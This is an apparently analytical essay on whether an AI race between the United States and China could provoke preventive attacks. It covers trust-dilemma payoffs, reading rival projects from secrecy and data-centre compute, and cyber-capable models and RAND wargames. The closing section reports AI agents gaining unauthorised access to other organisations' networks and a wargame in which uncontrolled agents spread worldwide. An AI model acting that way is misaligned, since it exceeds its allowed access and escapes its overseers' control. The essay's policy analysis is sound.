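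Katzke and Futerman think that both states would prefer mutual restraint if each could trust the other. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with some simple payoffs. Each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let q be the probability that the rival is racing. Holding back is then worth 10 × (1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 2 × (1 − q) + q, so holding back is better when

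q < 8/9

On these figures, a state should race only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival is racing. This threshold depends on how much the states value mutual restraint. If restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state should race once it was more than 50 per cent sure. An announcement is dangerous in this model because it raises q, even if no research has begun. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly, without the numbers, that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

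The model doesn't include the option of attacking. For evidence on attacks, Katzke and Futerman cite an AI-race war game in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Two Moonshots put more weight on investment and on understanding the technology, but its players faced a different problem, because the Chinese programme had only just begun and an American company might already be ahead.

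### Speeches meant for a domestic audience

Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand superintelligence and act rationally on what they know. A rational rival would still have to judge whether an announced project was real. Politicians announce programmes to please voters, and agencies exaggerate threats to protect their budgets. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has used the supposed race with China to argue for policies including military partnerships and weaker regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

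American policy has also been less consistent than officials' speeches. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government certain it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to let its opponent buy the equipment. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy and technology controls are not yet as strict as they were in the nuclear arms race.

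This suggests a fourth way to avoid an attack, which is for rivals to think the project is mostly talk. Relying on that would be risky, because supporters of a large programme have to persuade Congress that it could transform the balance of power, and Chinese officials can read the same testimony. Katzke and Futerman point to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and looks forward to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An American reader may take this as optimism about democracy, but a member of the Chinese Communist Party is likely to remember that another communist party lost power that year.

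It isn't clear whether an announcement should raise or lower a rival's estimate of the danger. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a project is dangerous. If governments announce 60 per cent of dangerous projects and 30 per cent of harmless ones, an announcement raises that estimate to about 10 per cent. But a government that wanted a disabling advantage and feared an attack would have good reason to keep its project secret. If governments announced only 20 per cent of dangerous projects and still 30 per cent of harmless ones, an announcement would lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. An analyst who accepts Katzke and Futerman's account of the danger should probably expect a serious project to be hidden.

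### What a silence can reveal

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made the best-known inference from secrecy. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. As the historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he found no response in the American journals and almost nothing new on fission, and the field's leading physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

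Flyorov was right, and his reasoning was good. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and scientists normally want credit for their discoveries, so it was very unlikely that so many had lost interest at the same time. If such a silence would accompany 90 per cent of secret weapons projects but only 5 per cent of ordinary changes in a field, observing it would raise the probability of a secret project from 5 per cent to about 49 per cent.

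Even so, the silence was a poor guide to timing. American physicists began withholding fission papers in 1940, mainly to avoid helping Germany, more than a year before Roosevelt committed the country to building a bomb. A reader who immediately noticed the gap would have inferred a weapons programme that did not yet exist. Soviet spies also gave Stalin's government better evidence than the journals by obtaining British documents on the subject in 1941. The Soviet Union restarted its own nuclear research in the autumn of 1942. It was fighting Germany as America's ally, so attacking the American project was out of the question.

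The inference Flyorov drew from missing papers is much weaker for AI, because companies routinely keep secrets from one another. A laboratory may not publish a better training method for fear that a competitor will copy it. It may also hold back a model that is unsafe or too expensive to run. If 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 80 per cent of harmless ones stop publishing important results, silence raises the probability that a project is dangerous from 5 per cent to only 5.6 per cent.

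A change in who is silent would be more informative than silence alone. Suppose several senior researchers from competing companies stopped appearing in public within a few weeks, and all of them had moved near the same government site. Commercial rivalry could not easily explain this, since rivals don't usually pool their best staff. A laboratory that suddenly abandoned a profitable product without telling customers why would also be worth investigating. Neither sign would prove that the project was close to superintelligence, and a careful government could avoid both by leaving the researchers in their current jobs and signing a secret contract with their employer.

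### A project's value as a trigger

Outsiders can see public projects quite well, particularly in the United States, where Congress debates most spending in the open and reporters investigate new agencies. China's budget is harder to follow, and either government could hide money in a classified programme. CNAS recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. That would be more useful than collecting speeches, but analysts would still have to decide what a system was for.

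The announcement of a project is little evidence of how close a rival is to a disabling advantage. CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A credible announcement places the rival in the first phase but does not show that it has reached the second, and CNAS warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. Even a state that had AGI would need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost before it gained much power.

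The most specific evidence of a government superintelligence project would be several government actions together, such as giving chips a top priority rating, signing classified contracts with competing laboratories, and ordering those laboratories to reserve their best models for the state. Each has an innocent explanation, and a government worried about cyberattacks might take all of them for defensive reasons. But a harmless project would be much less likely to involve all of them than any one.

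An announcement comes early, perhaps too early for a strike to achieve much. When a government first proposes a project, there may be no special laboratory to sabotage and no trained system to disable. An attacker could hit commercial data centres instead, but it would be starting a conflict over a plan that legislators might never fund. Diplomacy is a better use of the time, as is theft if the project goes ahead. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

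Rivals might have much less time to act on the more specific signs than they would have had in the 1940s. After the US Army took over the bomb programme in 1942, it spent nearly three years building factories and producing material before the first test. A government that took over a leading AI laboratory today would have trained models, experienced staff and working data centres on the first day.

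## A sudden expansion of computing power, and the DeepSeek surprise

Data centres are the part of any AI project that foreigners can see most easily, because chip orders, huge buildings and heavy electricity use are hard to hide. A trailing state could therefore treat a sudden jump in the leader's compute as its trigger for a strike, and could gather much of the evidence from commercial satellites and public records.

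Epoch AI already does this work in public. In September 2026 the largest site in its records was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the site at 946 MW of IT power, the power for the computers themselves. By 6 November another site had overtaken it, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A later count by Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 MW.

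### Estimating a site from above

In satellite pictures, a modern AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. American companies normally need a local air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the permit documents often give details that the pictures leave out, such as the number of generators and the power of each.

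The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the owner has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on the number and size of the fans. Epoch counts the units at a site, multiplies by the capacity of each, and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same capacity.

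Other estimates are rougher. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 946 MW, that means between about 680 and 1,320 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. When Epoch's researchers first studied a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, they mistook its condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. One of Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch thinks its database covers about 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, and possibly as little as 30 per cent. A national intelligence service has better satellites and can intercept purchase orders, but it would be looking for data centres whose owners were trying to hide them.

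### From megawatts to a training run

An analyst who knows the power of a site can estimate how large a model its owner could train there. For Colossus 2 the calculation has four steps:

1. **Chips.** Company filings that Epoch cites describe about 440,000 Nvidia chips of the B200 and B300 types. Dividing 946 MW among them gives 2.15 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and network. An analyst who knew only the power and the type of chip could use that figure to work backwards to 440,000.
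2. **Speed.** Each chip can perform at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that Epoch believes most leading developers use for training. The whole site can therefore perform 2.2 × 10²¹.
3. **Time.** Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the theoretical maximum is 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations.
4. **Waste.** Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 40 per cent of their maximum, the run uses about 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations.

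Epoch's largest published estimate of the computation used to train a model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4. The whole Colossus 2 site could match that in under a week, and a 90-day run there would use about fourteen times as many operations. Developers seldom disclose these numbers, so newer models may have used more.

The compute estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, but not enough to make the site look harmless. Using 16-bit arithmetic would halve it, and if the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the result would fall between 4.9 and 9.6 × 10²⁷. The most important assumption is that the owner devotes the entire site to one run, which satellite images cannot confirm. But even a tenth of the site could support a run somewhat larger than Grok 4's while the rest served customers.

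### The same chips with paying customers

Colossus 2 could also spend those 90 days answering questions. If its model used 100 billion parameters, the numbers learned in training, to produce each token (a word or part of a word), each token would take about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Chips are usually less busy when serving customers than when training, so this estimate assumes that they reach 10 per cent of their maximum speed. The site would then produce about 1.1 billion tokens a second, enough for 95 million people to use a million tokens each per day.

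Both uses would look the same from above. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, but says it sometimes cannot find out who uses a data centre, or how much of it, because rental agreements are often secret. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of an older site nearby. That gave Anthropic the equivalent of 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips without anyone building anything.

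Closer inspection can show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the signs its researchers used at a site in Inner Mongolia: colour distortions that moving fans leave in satellite images, vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. These signs don't show what the computers are doing.

The pattern of electricity use might reveal more. The power used to serve customers should rise and fall with the working day, while a large training run should draw fairly steady power for weeks. A spy who could read the site's electricity meter might notice the difference, unless the owner filled the quiet hours with experiments. But the meter would be least useful for detecting automated AI research, the activity that a rival fears most. Such research need not look like a training run, because thousands of AI agents writing code and analysing results use chips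 in much the same way as agents that work for customers.

Internet traffic is probably a better clue. Customers send requests from outside, whereas a laboratory's own agents can work almost entirely within the site. A busy data centre with little outside traffic would suggest internal research, but an intelligence service monitoring that traffic might learn nothing more, and internal research is normal. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or final training runs.

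### Stockpiles and ordinary growth

In Arnold's hypothetical example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence. Chinese buyers had another innocent reason to stockpile in November 2026, when they feared that Washington would tighten its restrictions, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Companies tried to reserve Nvidia capacity in foreign data centres, and traders began hoarding restricted chips inside China.

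News of a possible ban should change how an analyst interprets a chip stockpile. If 70 per cent of dangerous projects and 20 per cent of harmless ones hoard chips in normal times, evidence of hoarding raises the probability that a project is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 16 per cent. When a ban is likely, many more harmless companies will hoard. If the rates rise to 80 and 60 per cent, the same evidence raises the probability to less than 7 per cent. An analyst in Washington could therefore overestimate the danger if she forgets that her own government is about to impose a ban.

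Growth that would be startling in most industries is normal in AI computing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. An analyst who watched only Colossus 2 would have reported a fourfold jump in power capacity in eight months, from 239 MW in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026. But its computing capacity in June, equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips, was about 3.7 times that of the largest site a year earlier, which is close to the trend.

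### A better model from a smaller run

More compute does not always mean a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. Had the old pattern continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for its initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

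The explanation lies in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast collection of text. In post-training, the developer improves its behaviour and its ability to solve problems. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of teaching models to reason then made extra post-training very productive. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance, though it warns that the number is rough. In its example, the cost of training a model falls from $202 million to $22 million.

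OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected the next generation of models to return to larger runs. A foreign analyst who measured progress by the size of the final training run would have seen a decline while OpenAI was investing more and producing better models.

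Some people in Washington made a similar mistake for different reasons, according to *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a commentary from the time. It describes officials who decided that GPT-5 was a failure and AGI was no longer a worry, even though the new models were the best in their classes. The author clearly disliked the policies this view supported, so the account of official opinion may be one-sided. But a disappointing launch could plausibly reassure a government even when it has reason to be alarmed.

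### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

In January 2025 American officials had the opposite experience, when DeepSeek, a Chinese company with relatively little compute, produced a model close to the best American ones. The model, DeepSeek-R1, roughly matched o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Investors had assumed that such models required enormous numbers of chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

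Many reports put the cost of R1 at less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gave $5.6 million for V3's final training run, and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 DeepSeek disclosed in the journal *Nature* that the further training that turned V3 into R1 had cost $294,000. Neither figure included the cost of buying the company's chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The final run was cheap, but a newcomer could not have repeated the whole effort with $6 million.

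Satellites would have been little help in spotting DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months. Servers of that kind would together draw about 3 MW, while Epoch's ranking generally starts at about 100 MW. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, puts the pre-training of a later version of R1 at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. Colossus 2, at the speed assumed above, could do that many operations in an hour.

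Officials did not need satellites, however, because DeepSeek had published V3 and its technical report about four weeks before R1. According to *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication that Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers, senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 still surprised them, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had not followed up their initial research with a warning. This evidence is indirect, since an agency may have sent a warning that nobody read. American policy had also focused on denying China the best chips, which made it easy to assume that a laboratory without them would stay well behind.

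R1 was a missed sign of progress, but nothing suggests that a disabling advantage was near. DeepSeek had roughly matched an existing American model, and it let anyone download the result. A government that attacked in the first week of alarm would have been relying on a misleading figure for the model's cost.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

DeepSeek's low costs were part of a longer trend. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this gain from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to fourteen months), a gain of 2.8-fold a year.

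The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to decide how large a data centre has to be before it is worrying. On the assumptions used for Colossus 2, a developer could repeat a run of Grok 4's size in 90 days with about 69 MW of modern Nvidia hardware. The power needed for a model of equal ability would then fall as follows:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Now | After one year | After two years |
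|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 69 MW | 28 MW | 11 MW |
| 3-fold | 69 MW | 23 MW | 8 MW |
| 10-fold | 69 MW | 7 MW | 0.7 MW |

After two years at the slowest rate, an agency would still be looking for a fair-sized industrial site, while at the fastest rate the equipment would fit inside an ordinary office building. Small sites are less alarming than these estimates suggest, because the table concerns an ability that developers have already reached. A leader seeking a disabling advantage would want both the new methods and the largest data centre. A small site would be dangerous mainly if its owner had found a method that everyone else had missed.

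### How much compute China has

American analysts face a harder version of the counting problem when they look at China, because much of its compute is smuggled, rented abroad or built from domestic chips of uncertain quality. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written in spring 2026, estimates a total equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips. That is roughly 14 per cent of the 20 million in Epoch's count for the leading chip designers. The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals:

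| Source of Chinese compute | H100 equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on the needs of Chinese models, came to nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is the right order of magnitude. It raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

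The best evidence of smuggling comes from paperwork and computer networks. Bloomberg found banned Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre by reading loan documents in which Chinese firms had offered the machines as collateral (The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). An Israeli security firm detected 32 restricted B300 chips in China Telecom's network through externally visible monitoring software, but could not tell where the chips were (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Nvidia called the quantity of smuggled chips "a drop in the bucket". ChinaTalk's estimate is much larger than that suggests, although many of the chips may be in small clusters that are little use for training a leading model.

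Not knowing the type of chip also makes a power estimate less useful. Huawei's site at Horinger has 170 MW and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that a Chinese data centre ran on Huawei chips, when it actually ran on smuggled Blackwells, would underestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at just 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Even so, if Horinger's chips also ran at 40 per cent of their maximum, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the same as the estimate for Grok 4. It would probably manage less in practice, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. DeepSeek plans a much larger site of about 1 GW in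 the same region, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

Renting is the largest item in the table and the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of communication delays. A reader reasonably objects in a comment under the article that the chips within one foreign site can train a model together however far away the customer is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese groups' work on leased overseas chips can include training, and that the White House accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of using Blackwell chips in Thailand. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to such rentals, and by August an American agency was mapping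 them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In November Washington issued a rule to curb them (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

If ChinaTalk's middle estimates are right, over a third of China's compute is in data centres that others own. Washington could try to remove some of it by pressuring the owners, which is far less dangerous than sabotage or missiles. Washington could also cause a sudden rise in Chinese compute by selling more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States exported three million H200 chips in a year. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so the sale would roughly double ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. A later American administration might mistake the new data centres for a Chinese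 crash programme.

### Choosing when to strike a building site

Compute is the most visible of the possible triggers, at least when the leader builds its own large data centres at home, and rivals usually get early warning of an expansion. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch's data, reports that construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Some owners build faster, such as SpaceXAI, which began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had its first chips running by October.

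The early warning is of limited use to an attacker. Epoch estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. An attacker that struck before the chips arrived would destroy at most a third of the investment, and the owner could send the chips elsewhere. It could do far more damage by waiting until the chips were in place, but Colossus 2 could then match the computing used to train Grok 4 within a week. A leader that rented an existing site, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, might give no visible warning.

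The trailing state would also have to decide how much compute was too much. Most successful AI companies want more of it, so expansion is weak evidence that a project is dangerous. A fixed limit would also soon be out of date. If the trailing state resolved to attack any site with twice the computing capacity of today's largest, an ordinary commercial data centre would exceed that limit in about seven months if the current trend continued.

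## A sudden cyber capability: Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and RAND's exercises

A large data centre takes a year or more to build and cannot harm anyone by itself. But an AI model that can break into computer networks can be used as a weapon as soon as its owner chooses, and outsiders may not know it exists until then. The trailing state could therefore get no clear sign of a disabling advantage until the leader already has one.

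In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as an exceptional ability to find and exploit security weaknesses in software. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and declined to release it to the public. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the company said it had not deliberately trained some of these skills, which came with general improvements in the model. This makes such a capability harder for a foreign intelligence service to detect, because it would normally look for people building a weapon. Anthropic's engineers were building a better general-purpose model, and any laboratory doing the same might end up with a similar capability.

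### How Mythos performed in British tests

The best public evidence of what Mythos could do comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first reconnaissance to complete control. The Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

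In May the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete the Institute's other simulation, of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of that test.

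Ten attempts are too few to show that the capability was growing explosively, though an analyst who saw the success rate double in a month might report that it was. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better by luck roughly one time in six. The first success on the industrial test and the longer record are better evidence of a real improvement. Before April 2025 no model could complete the Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, and a year later Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

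The scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. The Institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving as it approached that limit. A government with a large data centre could probably get better results from the same model, so a rival relying on the published scores would underestimate what the model could do.

### From a simulated company to a military network

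The Institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The simulations had no security staff trying to stop the model, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the Institute is now building harder tests with active defences.

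The lack of any penalty for alarms matters a great deal, because an attacker with a 30 per cent success rate who could try ten times without consequences would succeed at least once 97 per cent of the time. But an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power could not count on a second try, because a failure might alert the defender, and it would have to defeat every important network at about the same time. With a 60 per cent chance against each of ten networks, the model would defeat all ten only about 0.6 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which understates the attacker's chances if the networks share the same weaknesses. The 60 per cent figure is generous to the attacker, however, because it is the newer Mythos's score against a company with no defenders, and a military can cut its most important systems off from outside networks.

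The tests are more informative about civilian infrastructure. American officials have long warned that China could delay US forces by sabotaging the ports, railways and airports they move through (Defense One, 2026). Private companies run most of these, and some are probably defended more like the Institute's simulated company than like a missile base. A state could therefore gain a real military advantage from a model like Mythos even if the model couldn't help it compromise any nuclear weapons.

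*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and that most have been useful only tactically. Sulmeyer attributes this to three characteristics of such operations and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. A government that treated a model's high hacking score as proof of a disabling advantage would be assuming that AI had already removed these limits.

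### A restricted release, seen from abroad

Anthropic gave a limited version of Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing, instead of selling it to everyone. ChinaTalk names eleven of them, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase.

There is a good safety argument for this. Criminals could do a lot of damage with Mythos, and defenders need time to repair their software before anyone else has a similar model. China gets some of the benefit too. For example, Mythos found and repaired a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a free video library that programmers use worldwide. But Glasswing does much less for software that only Chinese banks and power stations use. The repairs might also close vulnerabilities that Chinese spies had been exploiting. Beijing would then lose access to American networks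 just as American companies acquired a better tool for breaking into Chinese ones.

In June the US government imposed an export control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026) reports that dozens of security experts asked the government to lift the order, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. Until then, a Chinese official could have attributed the restrictions to the company's caution. After the order, the official could reasonably think that Washington also regarded the model as a strategic asset.

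OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was similarly hard for outsiders to assess. On September 1, OpenAI rated it as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 edition of that framework reserved the level for models that could attack hardened systems without human help, a far higher standard than defeating the Institute's simulated company. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A foreign analyst can learn little from the public version, so she has only OpenAI's own alarming rating to go on.

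### What Chinese officials and analysts said

The first Chinese reactions to Mythos were fairly calm. ChinaTalk found that China's technology media mostly accepted Anthropic's claims, with slightly grudging respect, and that a writer for GeekPark defended the decision not to release the model publicly.

By August, officials in Beijing were worried that someone might use models like Mythos as offensive weapons, according to unnamed sources in *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. They also questioned why Anthropic would not let China use the models for normal purposes. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made the concern public in a rare official article on the dangers of AI, naming Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI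 models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026).

Chinese observers also doubt that a private American company can keep such a capability from the US government. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, told Bloomberg that people in China worried about American AI companies sharing customer data with the US government or military. In March, before Mythos, Chinese commentators followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over military access to Anthropic's models. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that some concluded Washington could compel such access. The dispute can also support the opposite view, because a government that already controlled Anthropic would not have needed to pressure it.

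China's known actions look very little like preparation for an attack on American laboratories. Its cybersecurity firms and elite universities began improving their defensive and offensive skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). Zafar's *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026) reports that officials met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting access to China's best models. Bloomberg's sources said that Beijing was not preparing any immediate action against American AI developers, but was considering measures, including sanctions and trade blacklists, in case Washington moved against Chinese companies.

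This is the closest event so far to a real test of a cyber trigger. The trailing state's security minister publicly called the capability a danger, and the state visibly responded with defensive work, secrecy and plans for trade measures. Beijing may have done more, since covert sabotage would not appear in news reports. If China restricts its own models, American analysts will find it harder to judge how far behind China is.

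### Six sessions of Cyber Surprise

The players in Cyber Surprise, a RAND exercise from the same series as Two Moonshots, were much more willing to attack. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article about the results in the newsletter Faster, Please!, RAND ran the scenario six times in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials played the American president's cabinet-level advisers.

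In this scenario the United States is the trailing state. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse software, write it and fix its vulnerabilities. Once the system is in use, American spies begin losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks, because China is fixing the weaknesses they relied on faster than anyone has before. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banks and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but China may have lost control of its AI, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion.

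Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit any remaining access to Chinese networks. Others suggested intelligence operations to steal the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power, which they thought could justify the risk of retaliation.

Their reasoning makes sense under the earlier calculation, which also shows how dangerous it is. Covert sabotage was better than doing nothing once a state was 25 per cent sure of the danger. But if American access to Chinese networks were permanent, and a few weeks would show whether the danger was real, it would be better to wait at any level of doubt, because the same sabotage would still be possible later. If the access is about to disappear, waiting has no benefit and the threshold returns to 25 per cent. China could therefore provoke an attack by making repairs to its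 own software that any government is entitled to make.

The players most wanted to know what LING MAO could do, how far comparable American models had progressed, and who was behind the attacks. The question about American models should be the easiest to answer, since a president can ask the companies. Attacking a nuclear power over its lead would make no sense if an American laboratory had already caught up. Players also wanted plans, written before any crisis, for protecting infrastructure, managing the economic disruption and working with allies.

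These sessions are weak evidence of what a real government would do. RAND's exercises in this series normally last two hours and have ten to 16 participants, who need no preparation and discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up. At that rate, the six sessions involved between 60 and 96 people, none of whom would have faced the consequences of a failed attack. Cyber Surprise does show that well-informed people can find a preventive attack attractive even while complaining that they know almost nothing about the target. RAND has since developed a game called Breakwater to explore when competitors in the AI race might turn to preventive action, including cyberattacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the first plays and treats their results as initial observations and hypotheses.

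### Accident or attack

In 2026, AI agents belonging to American laboratories gained access to other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. If a government found such an agent in the network of one of its power companies, it might not know whether a laboratory had lost control of the agent or a rival state had sent it.

RAND explored this problem in another exercise, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. In each of its four runs, players first faced a massive cyberattack that the US government could not attribute. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's networks. Players' preferred responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and these responses were incompatible. A government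 that believes the incident was an accident needs the laboratory's engineers to help it find and stop the agents, but if it believes it was attacked, it may want to disable the computers those engineers would use.

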